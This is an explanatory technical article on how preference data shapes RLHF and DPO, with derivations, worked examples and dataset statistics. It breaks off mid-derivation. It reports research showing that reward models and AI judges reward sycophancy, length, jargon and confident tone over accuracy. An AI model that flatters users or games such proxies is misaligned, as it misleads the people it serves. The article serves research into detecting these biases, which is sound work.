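# How preference data limits what DPO and RLHF learn: when length, brevity or style stands in for the intended property

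## Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers adjust the model using comparisons between answers. By then the model has learned to continue text by training on a large body of it, and has usually learned to follow instructions by training on worked examples. Developers then collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. They train on these pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

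Both methods can learn unintended patterns in the pairs. If the chosen answers are more accurate than the rejected ones and also happen to be shorter, training can push the model toward short answers as well as, or instead of, accurate ones. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) also lists politeness, formatting and agreement with the user as attributes that models can learn this way.

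### Where the labels come from

Developers use comparisons when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as the helpfulness of an essay. Lambert adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is far easier for both people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Comparisons also mean that labellers don't have to apply a numerical scale consistently across thousands of answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes comparisons as often easier and more reliable than scores.

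The labellers may be people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. About 40 hired contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set produced many times that number of pairs.

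Human labels are expensive, and Lambert reports that many new teams use an AI judge instead. A common method, used for the UltraFeedback dataset, is to rate several answers to a prompt and pair the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer they preferred. The label "chosen" is also relative. As Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one merely less wrong.

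### From labels to a reward model

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the answers, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward, the hidden score behind the choices. Then the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

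$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is one point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is three points higher wins about 95%.

The reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a language model whose last layer gives way to one that outputs a single number. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser), developers train it to minimise

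$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs in the dataset. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected answer's score. Nothing else about the two answers enters the formula.

Real choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The model leaves little room for cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, but Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences contain them. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) found a cyclic component in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers. This component was larger than sampling noise could explain, and no single score per answer can reproduce it. Developers mostly accept the misfit because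 the model gives them a loss they can minimise.

### The objective and its optimum

The second half of RLHF trains the language model itself. Researchers call this model the policy, $\pi$, and treat it as a probability distribution over answers: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes $y$ when the prompt is $x$. Training starts from a frozen copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and looks for the policy that maximises

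$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second subtracts a penalty for straying from the reference model, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures: the average, over answers the policy writes, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The number $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Developers want the penalty partly because the reward model learned from answers much like the reference model's, and its scores become less trustworthy further away.

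In RLHF, developers approach the maximum by reinforcement learning: the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the maximum also has an exact formula, and DPO rests on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it as follows. Writing out the KL term and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising

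$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution over answers, except that it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, repairs that and gives

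$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

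Because of that exponential, a modest error in the reward can cause a very large error in behaviour. If the reference model gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by one point, then at $\beta = 0.5$, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarising Reddit posts, the optimal policy writes the higher-reward answer about seven times as often as the other. At their default of $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000.

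### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for $\pi^*$ is no use directly, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues run it backwards instead. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two rewards matters, and both answers in a pair share the same prompt. The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

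$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$. Each of the two answers then contributes one term of the form

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

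the implicit reward. Making the observed choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. The implicit reward is positive for answers that training has made more likely than they were under the reference model, negative for those it has made less likely, and zero for every answer before the first update. A DPO-trained model is therefore also a reward model, and a flaw in the pairs that would distort an explicit reward can distort the implicit one too.

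Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that DPO's exact equivalence with RLHF assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over answers. A real network has finitely many parameters and cannot adjust each probability independently. They construct a case with three answers and a one-parameter policy that can make the second-best answer more likely only by making the best one less likely. When nearly all the comparisons are between the second-best answer and the worst, DPO makes that trade, and the average reward ends up lower than where it started. This happens even with unlimited data generated by the Bradley–Terry model. Which answers developers compare, and how often, can therefore matter as much as whether the labels are right.

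### What a pair leaves open

Suppose a developer wants a model that answers factual questions accurately. One prompt is "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" The first answer is "1989". The other is two paragraphs on the Cold War and gives the year as 1991. The labeller correctly marks the short answer as chosen.

The pair records that the first answer won, but not why. The winner is accurate, but it is also shorter, has no paragraph breaks and offers no background, and each of those differences would explain the label just as well. If the chosen answers on most prompts are both more accurate and shorter, brevity predicts the labels nearly as well as accuracy does.

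Accuracy here is the intended property, the thing the developer wants the labels to reward. Brevity is a proxy attribute, a feature that goes with the chosen answers in the data but is not what the developer wants to reward. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction between features a policy should learn to prefer, such as correctness and safety, and "spurious" features to which it should stay indifferent, such as formatting and length. Its ideal dataset has no spurious feature that is a useful predictor of the label. Moya and colleagues note that a spurious feature may well influence labellers. It is spurious because the developer does not want it to influence the finished model. The distinction therefore depends on the developer's purpose, and for someone building a voice assistant, brevity could be part of the intended property.

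The ambiguity can be complete, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a right answer scores 1 for accuracy and a wrong one scores 0, while an answer's brevity score falls by 1 for every additional 100 words. Suppose also that every training pair has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the right one is exactly 100 words shorter. The table shows how often three reward functions predict a win for the accurate answer, first on such pairs and then on new pairs where the accurate answer is 100 words longer.

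| Reward function | Accurate answer is shorter | Accurate answer is longer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| 2 × brevity | 88% | 12% |
| accuracy + brevity | 88% | 50% |

All three have exactly the same loss on the training pairs, so the labels give no reason to prefer one over another. Real data is less ambiguous, because the accurate answer is occasionally the longer one and is still preferred. Only pairs in which accuracy and brevity favor different answers, or in which one varies while the other stays fixed, can separate the two explanations.

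If labellers split nearly evenly between two answers, they may find the answers equally good, or they may not have looked closely enough to see the difference. Xing shows that comparisons alone cannot in general distinguish reward from attention.

Comparisons also leave the overall level of rewards for each prompt undetermined, but this is harmless. Adding any amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to every answer's reward leaves the differences between answers unchanged, so rewards of 5 and 3 predict the same choices as rewards of 105 and 103. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy also stays the same. The cancelled term $\beta \log Z(x)$ was such a shift. A raw score therefore means little by itself, and an answer scoring 7 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer scoring 4 on another.

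### Noise and systematic correlation

Labellers also make mistakes. In the InstructGPT project they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, reports only about 60% agreement among its authors on four-way comparisons for two of its tasks.

More data can compensate for random error of this kind. Suppose careful labellers would pick the accurate answer 90% of the time, but one label in ten is flipped by accident, regardless of answer length. The accurate answer then wins 82% of the time, so the apparent gap in quality is smaller but still favours the accurate answer. The standard error is about four percentage points with 100 pairs and about 0.4 with 10,000.

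Collecting more data does not correct a systematic correlation. If the chosen answer is the shorter one in 85% of pairs, a hundred times as many pairs from the same labellers and sources of answers would measure that share more precisely, but it would stay at 85%. The model would get the same misleading signal with less uncertainty. Moya and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of policies, that more data of the same kind does not remove the reliance on such features.

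Agreement between labellers does not rule out this problem, since labellers who all leaned toward short answers would often agree with one another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* similarly points out that when the labellers who supplied the training data also evaluate the model, a good result shows that the model has fitted their judgements but leaves open whether those judgements capture what the developers care about.

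AI judges can also be systematically biased. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two summaries better covered the important points of a post, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. It preferred the DPO model's summaries to a PPO-trained model's in 47% of comparisons, while human judges did so in 58%. When the prompt also asked for concision, GPT-4's figure rose to 54%. Collecting more verdicts with the first prompt would have made the 47% estimate more precise without removing the bias.

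## How an unintended attribute gets into preference pairs

An attribute such as length can become associated with the chosen answers when models or people write the answers, or when a person or an AI judge compares them.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "measurable preferences", the ways in which paired answers differ, from "expressed preferences", the differences that predict which answer won. Labellers can't favour or reject bulleted lists if both answers in every pair are lists. If most pairs contain a list and a paragraph, the labels may favour lists, depending on who judges the answers and what else the lists have in common.

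### Labellers like the attribute

Movva and colleagues looked for expressed preferences without deciding beforehand which attributes to test. They converted each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using about four of 32 learned features. They used a language model to describe each feature in words and a regression to estimate how much the feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in word count fixed.

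In Chatbot Arena votes, answers with headings, lists and bold type had a win rate 19 percentage points higher. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about users' values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points.

These are correlations, and a bulleted answer may also have better organised content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested formatting more directly by having GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions to be more structured while changing nothing else. Three people compared each pair of versions. Reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. So people seem to like lists for their own sake, at least for short, single-sentence questions.

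Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's annotators prefer paragraphs, but a model trained on the pooled labels learns the majority's preference and applies it to everyone.

Labellers may also like answers that agree with the user. Early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In this study, GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, on 23 features such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the features captured most of what a far larger model could predict.

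Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer was preferred, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's probability of being preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later qualified this finding by re-examining HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was correct. Preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest margins often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A count of preferred answers that agree with the user therefore includes both flattery and correct answers to users who were right.

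Lambert also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should label the answers, since that person may reward agreement with their own opinions. Separating the roles is awkward in long conversations, because someone must pick an answer before the next turn can begin.

### Labellers cannot check the answer

A labeller with two minutes and no expertise has to judge answers by their visible features. Lambert, in *Beyond “Just Style”*, suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough, helpful or trustworthy to people evaluating them quickly. The labeller wants a thorough answer and uses length to guess which one that is, rather than liking length itself.

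Researchers can test whether people prefer an attribute itself by adding it to an answer and keeping everything else the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for technical jargon. They first examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets and which developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the chosen answer 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers added jargon to otherwise similar answers, people chose the jargon version only 20.9% of the time.

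So people mostly dislike jargon when it is the only difference between two answers. They likewise chose an artificially lengthened answer only 33.7% of the time. In ordinary pairs, jargon probably accompanies real expertise or is mistaken for it, and the label is the same in both cases. The two jargon measurements also used different labellers and questions, so the rewriting may not explain the whole gap.

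Sharma and colleagues tested how labellers judge claims they cannot verify. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. For each pair of answers, five crowd-workers without internet access chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the error and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

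The workers weren't the users who held the mistaken belief, so a liking for being agreed with cannot easily explain their errors, and they were more probably persuaded by the answers. The test was severe. The researchers picked each agreeable answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, and ordinary pairs would rarely contain such polished falsehoods.

Confidence can also stand in for usefulness. In HH-RLHF, Movva and colleagues found that answers expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question had a win rate 14 points lower. The labellers may have wanted a useful answer wherever one was possible, but a model trained on their choices could learn never to admit doubt.

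### AI judges have preferences of their own

Replacing people with an AI judge removes some of these problems and adds others. For example, Rafailov and colleagues observed that GPT-4 tended to prefer long summaries. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a larger gap between AI judges and people for sycophancy. They generated 100 questions in which the user expresses an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and rewrote the answers to validate the user more. People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time.

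If a developer used these judges to label such pairs, agreement would predict the chosen answer even though human labellers had been close to indifferent. The judges' preferences on length and vagueness also differed from people's. All three models have since been superseded, and their exact percentages may not carry over to newer judges. A developer can repeat the comparison at low cost by having people and the intended judge label the same hundred rewritten pairs before paying for a full dataset.

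### The two answers come from different sources

Length and style can also correlate with the label even when no labeller cares about them. This happens when the two answers come from different models and labellers usually prefer one model's answers.

Suppose model A uses emojis in 30% of its answers and model B in 5%, independently of each other. In pairs where exactly one answer has an emoji, that answer comes from model A 89% of the time. If the developer always marks A's answer as chosen because A is the stronger model, the emoji answer wins 89% of those pairs. Suppose instead that a judge labels each pair, ignores emojis, and picks A's answer 70% of the time on merit. The emoji answer still wins 66% of those pairs. If both answers came from the same model, it would win 50% of them.

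In a similar experiment, Huang and Goyal (2025, *DCRM*) generated answers to 60,000 prompts with two models, Gemma-2-9B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and built two preference datasets. In one, a reward model labelled each pair, and about 70% of the chosen answers came from Gemma. In the other, Gemma's answer was always chosen. They trained a Llama 2 and a Llama 3.2 model on each dataset with DPO and scored the trained models on four measures of chat quality.

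Training on the reward model's labels raised all eight scores above those of the starting models, while training on the fixed labels, with the same answers, left six of the eight below. The chosen answers contained more emojis than the rejected ones, and the trained models' output reflected the difference. Style probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the fixed rule also reversed about 30% of the reward model's labels, including cases where Mistral's answer may have been better.

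The way developers prompt a single model also affects which attributes vary between its answers. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to hold conversations about values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's differed mainly in topics and values.

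As a side effect of the second approach, answers in Community Alignment that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The annotators were probably rejecting off-topic answers, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

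Developers sometimes make a pair by prompting a model with and without a constraint, then marking the constrained answer as chosen. The two answers can also differ in ways the developers didn't intend. In Lambert's example, every sentence of a poem about a goldfish must start with "g". The unconstrained poem was also worse, so a model trained on the pair learns general quality along with the constraint.

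Rewriting an answer can introduce other changes, such as smoother phrasing. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the answer to add the attribute, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than one rewrite with the original, so that both versions had passed through the same model.

### A biased reward model selects the answers

Many developers now sample several answers from one model, score them with an existing reward model, and keep the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, instead of pairing answers at random. Huang and Goyal did this with five answers per prompt for their same-source datasets. The method produces pairs with a clear difference in score, but it also widens the gap in any attribute that raises the reward model's score.

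Suppose the quality and length of answers are independent and normally distributed, and the reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of quality and half a point for each standard deviation of length. If it labels two random answers, the chosen one is longer by 0.5 standard deviations on average. If the pair is instead the best and worst of five answers, the length gap grows to 1.0. The quality gap also doubles, from 1.0 to 2.1, so the pairs look better and the unwanted length signal is easy to miss.

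Sharma and colleagues provide the nearest documented case, though they studied how single answers are selected and did not train on the resulting pairs. They had a sycophantic model write 4,096 answers to each misconception and used a reward model to pick one. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An idealised selector that always preferred truthful answers still picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because some sets contained no truthful answer.

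The Claude 2 reward model was trained partly on the same HH-RLHF data in which agreement predicted human choices. Selecting answers with a reward model can thus carry a bias from old pairs into new ones. Such selection is not always harmful on balance. Even this reward model's selections were less sycophantic than answers drawn at random from the same model, though still more sycophantic than they needed to be.

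The same reward model preferred sycophantic answers to bare corrections 95% of the time. The corrections gave no explanation, while the sycophantic answers were elaborate and carefully selected. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually preferred it, though on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Much of the 95% may therefore reflect a preference for developed answers over curt ones.

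### The size of the imbalances in real datasets

The table lists some of the associations Movva and colleagues found. Each figure is the change in an answer's predicted win rate, in percentage points, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Attribute of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
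| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

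Some datasets contain opposite preferences. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's voters voted against refusals, often choosing toxic content instead, while HH-RLHF's annotators preferred answers that refused unethical requests. Developers who mix datasets may cancel out some preferences and strengthen others without noticing.

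The refusal pattern affects trained models. A small reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the pattern most strongly, it scored 46.2%.

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the table cannot show how much formatting matters relative to accuracy on factual prompts. Their features achieved only about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices, so other attributes may matter too.

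Bharadwaj and colleagues found that in Skywork pairs where only one answer was structured as a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. They also found that four reward models trained on Skywork data chose artificially lengthened answers 60.1% of the time, against 33.7% for people, and jargon-heavy ones 47.5% of the time, against 20.9%. Across five attributes (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons.

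Some of that disagreement is noise in the human verdicts. The researchers tested only 100 pairs per attribute. After they dropped ties and fully split votes, their weighted measure of agreement between labellers ranged from 71.9% for length to 85.7% for vagueness. The gaps of more than 25 points for length and jargon are harder to attribute to noise.

### A worked example with 1,000 pairs

An overall win rate can hide a proxy attribute. In a constructed dataset of 1,000 pairs, the two answers in each pair differ in both accuracy and length. The more accurate answer wins 850 pairs, and the shorter answer wins 800. The more accurate answer is also the shorter one in 750 pairs and the longer one in the other 250.

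The remaining counts follow from these. Let $a$ be the number of wins for the accurate answer among the 750 pairs, and $c$ its number of wins among the 250. Its total is

$$a + c = 850.$$

The shorter answer wins the same $a$ pairs among the 750, but among the 250 it wins whenever the accurate answer loses:

$$a + (250 - c) = 800.$$

Adding the two equations gives $2a + 250 = 1{,}650$, so $a = 700$ and $c = 150$.

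| | Accurate answer is shorter | Accurate answer is longer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer wins | 700 | 150 | 850 |
| Accurate answer loses | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The accurate answer won 850 comparisons, or 85%, but in 700 of them it was also the shorter answer, so a labeller who cared only about brevity could have made the same choices. Only the 250 pairs in which accuracy and brevity conflict can separate the two explanations. The accurate answer won 150 of these, or 60%. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 66%.

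The Bradley–Terry model turns the table into weights. Give the more accurate answer a reward advantage of $w_A$ and the shorter one an advantage of $w_B$. When one answer has both advantages, it wins 700 of 750 pairs, so

$$w_A + w_B = \log\frac{700}{50} \approx 2.64.$$

When they conflict, the accurate answer wins 150 of 250, so

$$w_A - w_B = \log\frac{150}{100} \approx 0.41.$$

Solving gives $w_A \approx 1.52$ and $w_B \approx 1.12$. A reward model that fits these pairs gives brevity nearly three-quarters as much weight as accuracy. Between two equally accurate answers, it would give the shorter one a 75% chance of being preferred. When accuracy requires a longer answer, it would give the accurate answer only a 60% chance of being preferred over a shorter, inaccurate one.

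The labellers may still not have cared about brevity. Perhaps the errors in those 250 pairs were subtler, or the long accurate answers contained irrelevant material. The developer cannot settle this from the counts, but can use them to decide to start by reading the 100 pairs in which a shorter, less accurate answer won.

### Checks before training

Developers can look for such problems before training. This matters because reward models are often trained on a few public datasets, as Shen, Sharma and Qin point out in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, and a flaw in one dataset can spread to many models.

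The simplest check is the mean difference in the attribute. For each pair, subtract the rejected answer's value from the chosen answer's and average the results:

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,\ell(y_w^{(i)}) - \ell(y_l^{(i)})\,\big],$$

where $\ell$ might be the number of words. A mean of −60 words is an obvious warning. A mean of zero is less reassuring than it looks. If the chosen answer is 20 words shorter in 80% of pairs and 80 words longer in the other 20%, the mean is exactly zero, yet the shorter answer wins four times out of five. Opposite patterns on different kinds of prompt can also cancel out, so the developer should calculate the mean separately for factual questions, essays, code and so on.

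A length-only rule, which predicts that the shorter answer always wins, can detect the first of these cases when its accuracy is compared with 50%. Accuracy well below 50% means that longer answers tend to win. For an attribute that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list, one can count only the pairs in which exactly one answer has it, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

The result should also be compared with the accuracy that a reward model can reach on the same data. On HH-RLHF, even the 52-billion-parameter reward model predicted only about 72% of choices, so a rule that ignored content and reached 65% would have captured most of the predictable signal. A high score does not prove that the attribute is spurious. Longer answers, for example, may win because they are more complete.

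To find that out, the developer has to count the conflicting pairs, in which the intended property favours one answer and the proxy attribute favours the other. This requires measuring the intended property separately, for example with a reference answer, a program that checks the result or an expert's careful verdict on a random sample. An AI judge that mistakes length for accuracy would miss the conflicting pairs.

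Both the number of conflicting pairs and their split matter. With 25 pairs, a 60–40 split could easily arise by chance. With 100 pairs, the same split is about two standard errors from even, and with 250 it is about three.

All these checks require someone to name the attribute first, and few developers would have thought to test for sustainability in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues' method can suggest candidate attributes, and its first two steps need only the answers. A developer can therefore see how the paired answers differ, and sample new ones if necessary, before paying anyone to label them.

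## Why training puts weight on the attribute

If the chosen answers in a dataset are usually shorter than the rejected ones, a model trained on those pairs may or may not come to prefer short answers. Moya and colleagues study this question using a simplified policy whose training they can solve approximately by hand. They prove that training puts some weight on a proxy attribute, such as brevity, in almost every case. But the exceptions include the case that the usual theory of preference data assumes.

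### DPO as logistic regression

The simplified policy describes each answer with a list of numerical features, $\phi(x,y)$. Some features measure the intended property and others measure proxy attributes. Moya and colleagues call the two groups "causal" and "spurious". The policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \phi(x,y))$, where $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. A positive weight on brevity makes shorter answers more likely, other things being equal.

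Write $\Delta\phi$ for the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and $\tilde\theta$ for the policy's weights minus the reference model's. The normalising constants cancel within a pair, just as $Z(x)$ did in the derivation of DPO, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta\, \tilde\theta^\top \Delta\phi)\big].$$

This is logistic regression, which predicts a two-way outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. Here the outcome is which answer won, and the measurements are the differences between the answers. With $\beta = 1$ and the reference weights at zero, the loss is the same as that of a linear reward model, so the results below also apply to the first stage of RLHF.

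### The first update

Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which here is

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(1 - \sigma(\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi\big].$$

The factor in front of $\Delta\phi$ is the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected answer winning. Before training, this probability is one half for every pair, so the first update is proportional to $\mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$, the mean chosen-minus-rejected difference in each feature. If the chosen answers are shorter on average, the first update raises the weight on brevity, regardless of why they are shorter.

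Later updates can undo this. Once the model favours answers that are both accurate and short, it predicts most of the winners with some confidence, so those pairs contribute less to each update. Pairs in which a long accurate answer beat a short inaccurate one contribute more, and they reduce the weight on brevity by an amount that depends on the data.

### Where training settles

To find the resting point, Moya and colleagues assume that the margins $\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta\phi$ stay small. They can then replace the logistic function $\sigma(z)$ with the straight line $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, which is off by less than 0.02 for $z$ between −1 and 1. The updates stop when

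$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies within pairs and how much the features vary together. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers flips the sign of every difference but leaves their products unchanged, so $\Sigma$ doesn't depend on the labels, and they affect the result only through $\mu$.

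With one intended feature $c$ and one proxy $s$, the proxy's weight works out to

$$\tilde\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

Moya and colleagues call the part with $\mu_s$ the "mean bias", because it comes from chosen answers having more of the proxy on average. They call the part with $\Sigma_{cs}$ "correlation leakage" and describe it as weight intended for the causal features leaking into the spurious ones.

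The word "leakage" is a little misleading in the most common situation, where accurate answers tend to be short and tend to win. The leakage term is then negative, so it reduces the weight on brevity. We would expect the winners to be short on average even if nobody cared about length. The leakage term subtracts that expected amount, and the remainder becomes the weight.

The subtraction can also give a negative result. Suppose accuracy and brevity go together, but the chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. Then only the leakage term remains, and the model learns to prefer long answers. This would happen if labellers valued accuracy and disliked brevity. Training can therefore teach a length preference even when the mean length difference is zero.

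### When the two terms cancel

Moya and colleagues prove that if either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ is nonzero, the proxy's weight is "generically" nonzero. The exceptions require the two terms to cancel exactly, which has probability zero if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are picked at random. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) put the conclusion more strongly in a less technical account of the work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*. They write that their theorems and experiments suggest DPO and RLHF make AIs care about every feature that correlates with true value in training. They say this holds even with unlimited data and no mislabelled pairs.

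But the labels tie $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ together, so the two are not free to take any values. The following check is not part of Moya and colleagues' paper. Suppose the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with true weights $\theta^\dagger$, and the true weight on the proxy is zero. Let $d$ be the first answer's features minus the second's, before anyone has labelled the pair. The first answer wins with probability $\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top} d)$, and then $\Delta\phi = d$. Otherwise $\Delta\phi = -d$. Averaging over both outcomes gives

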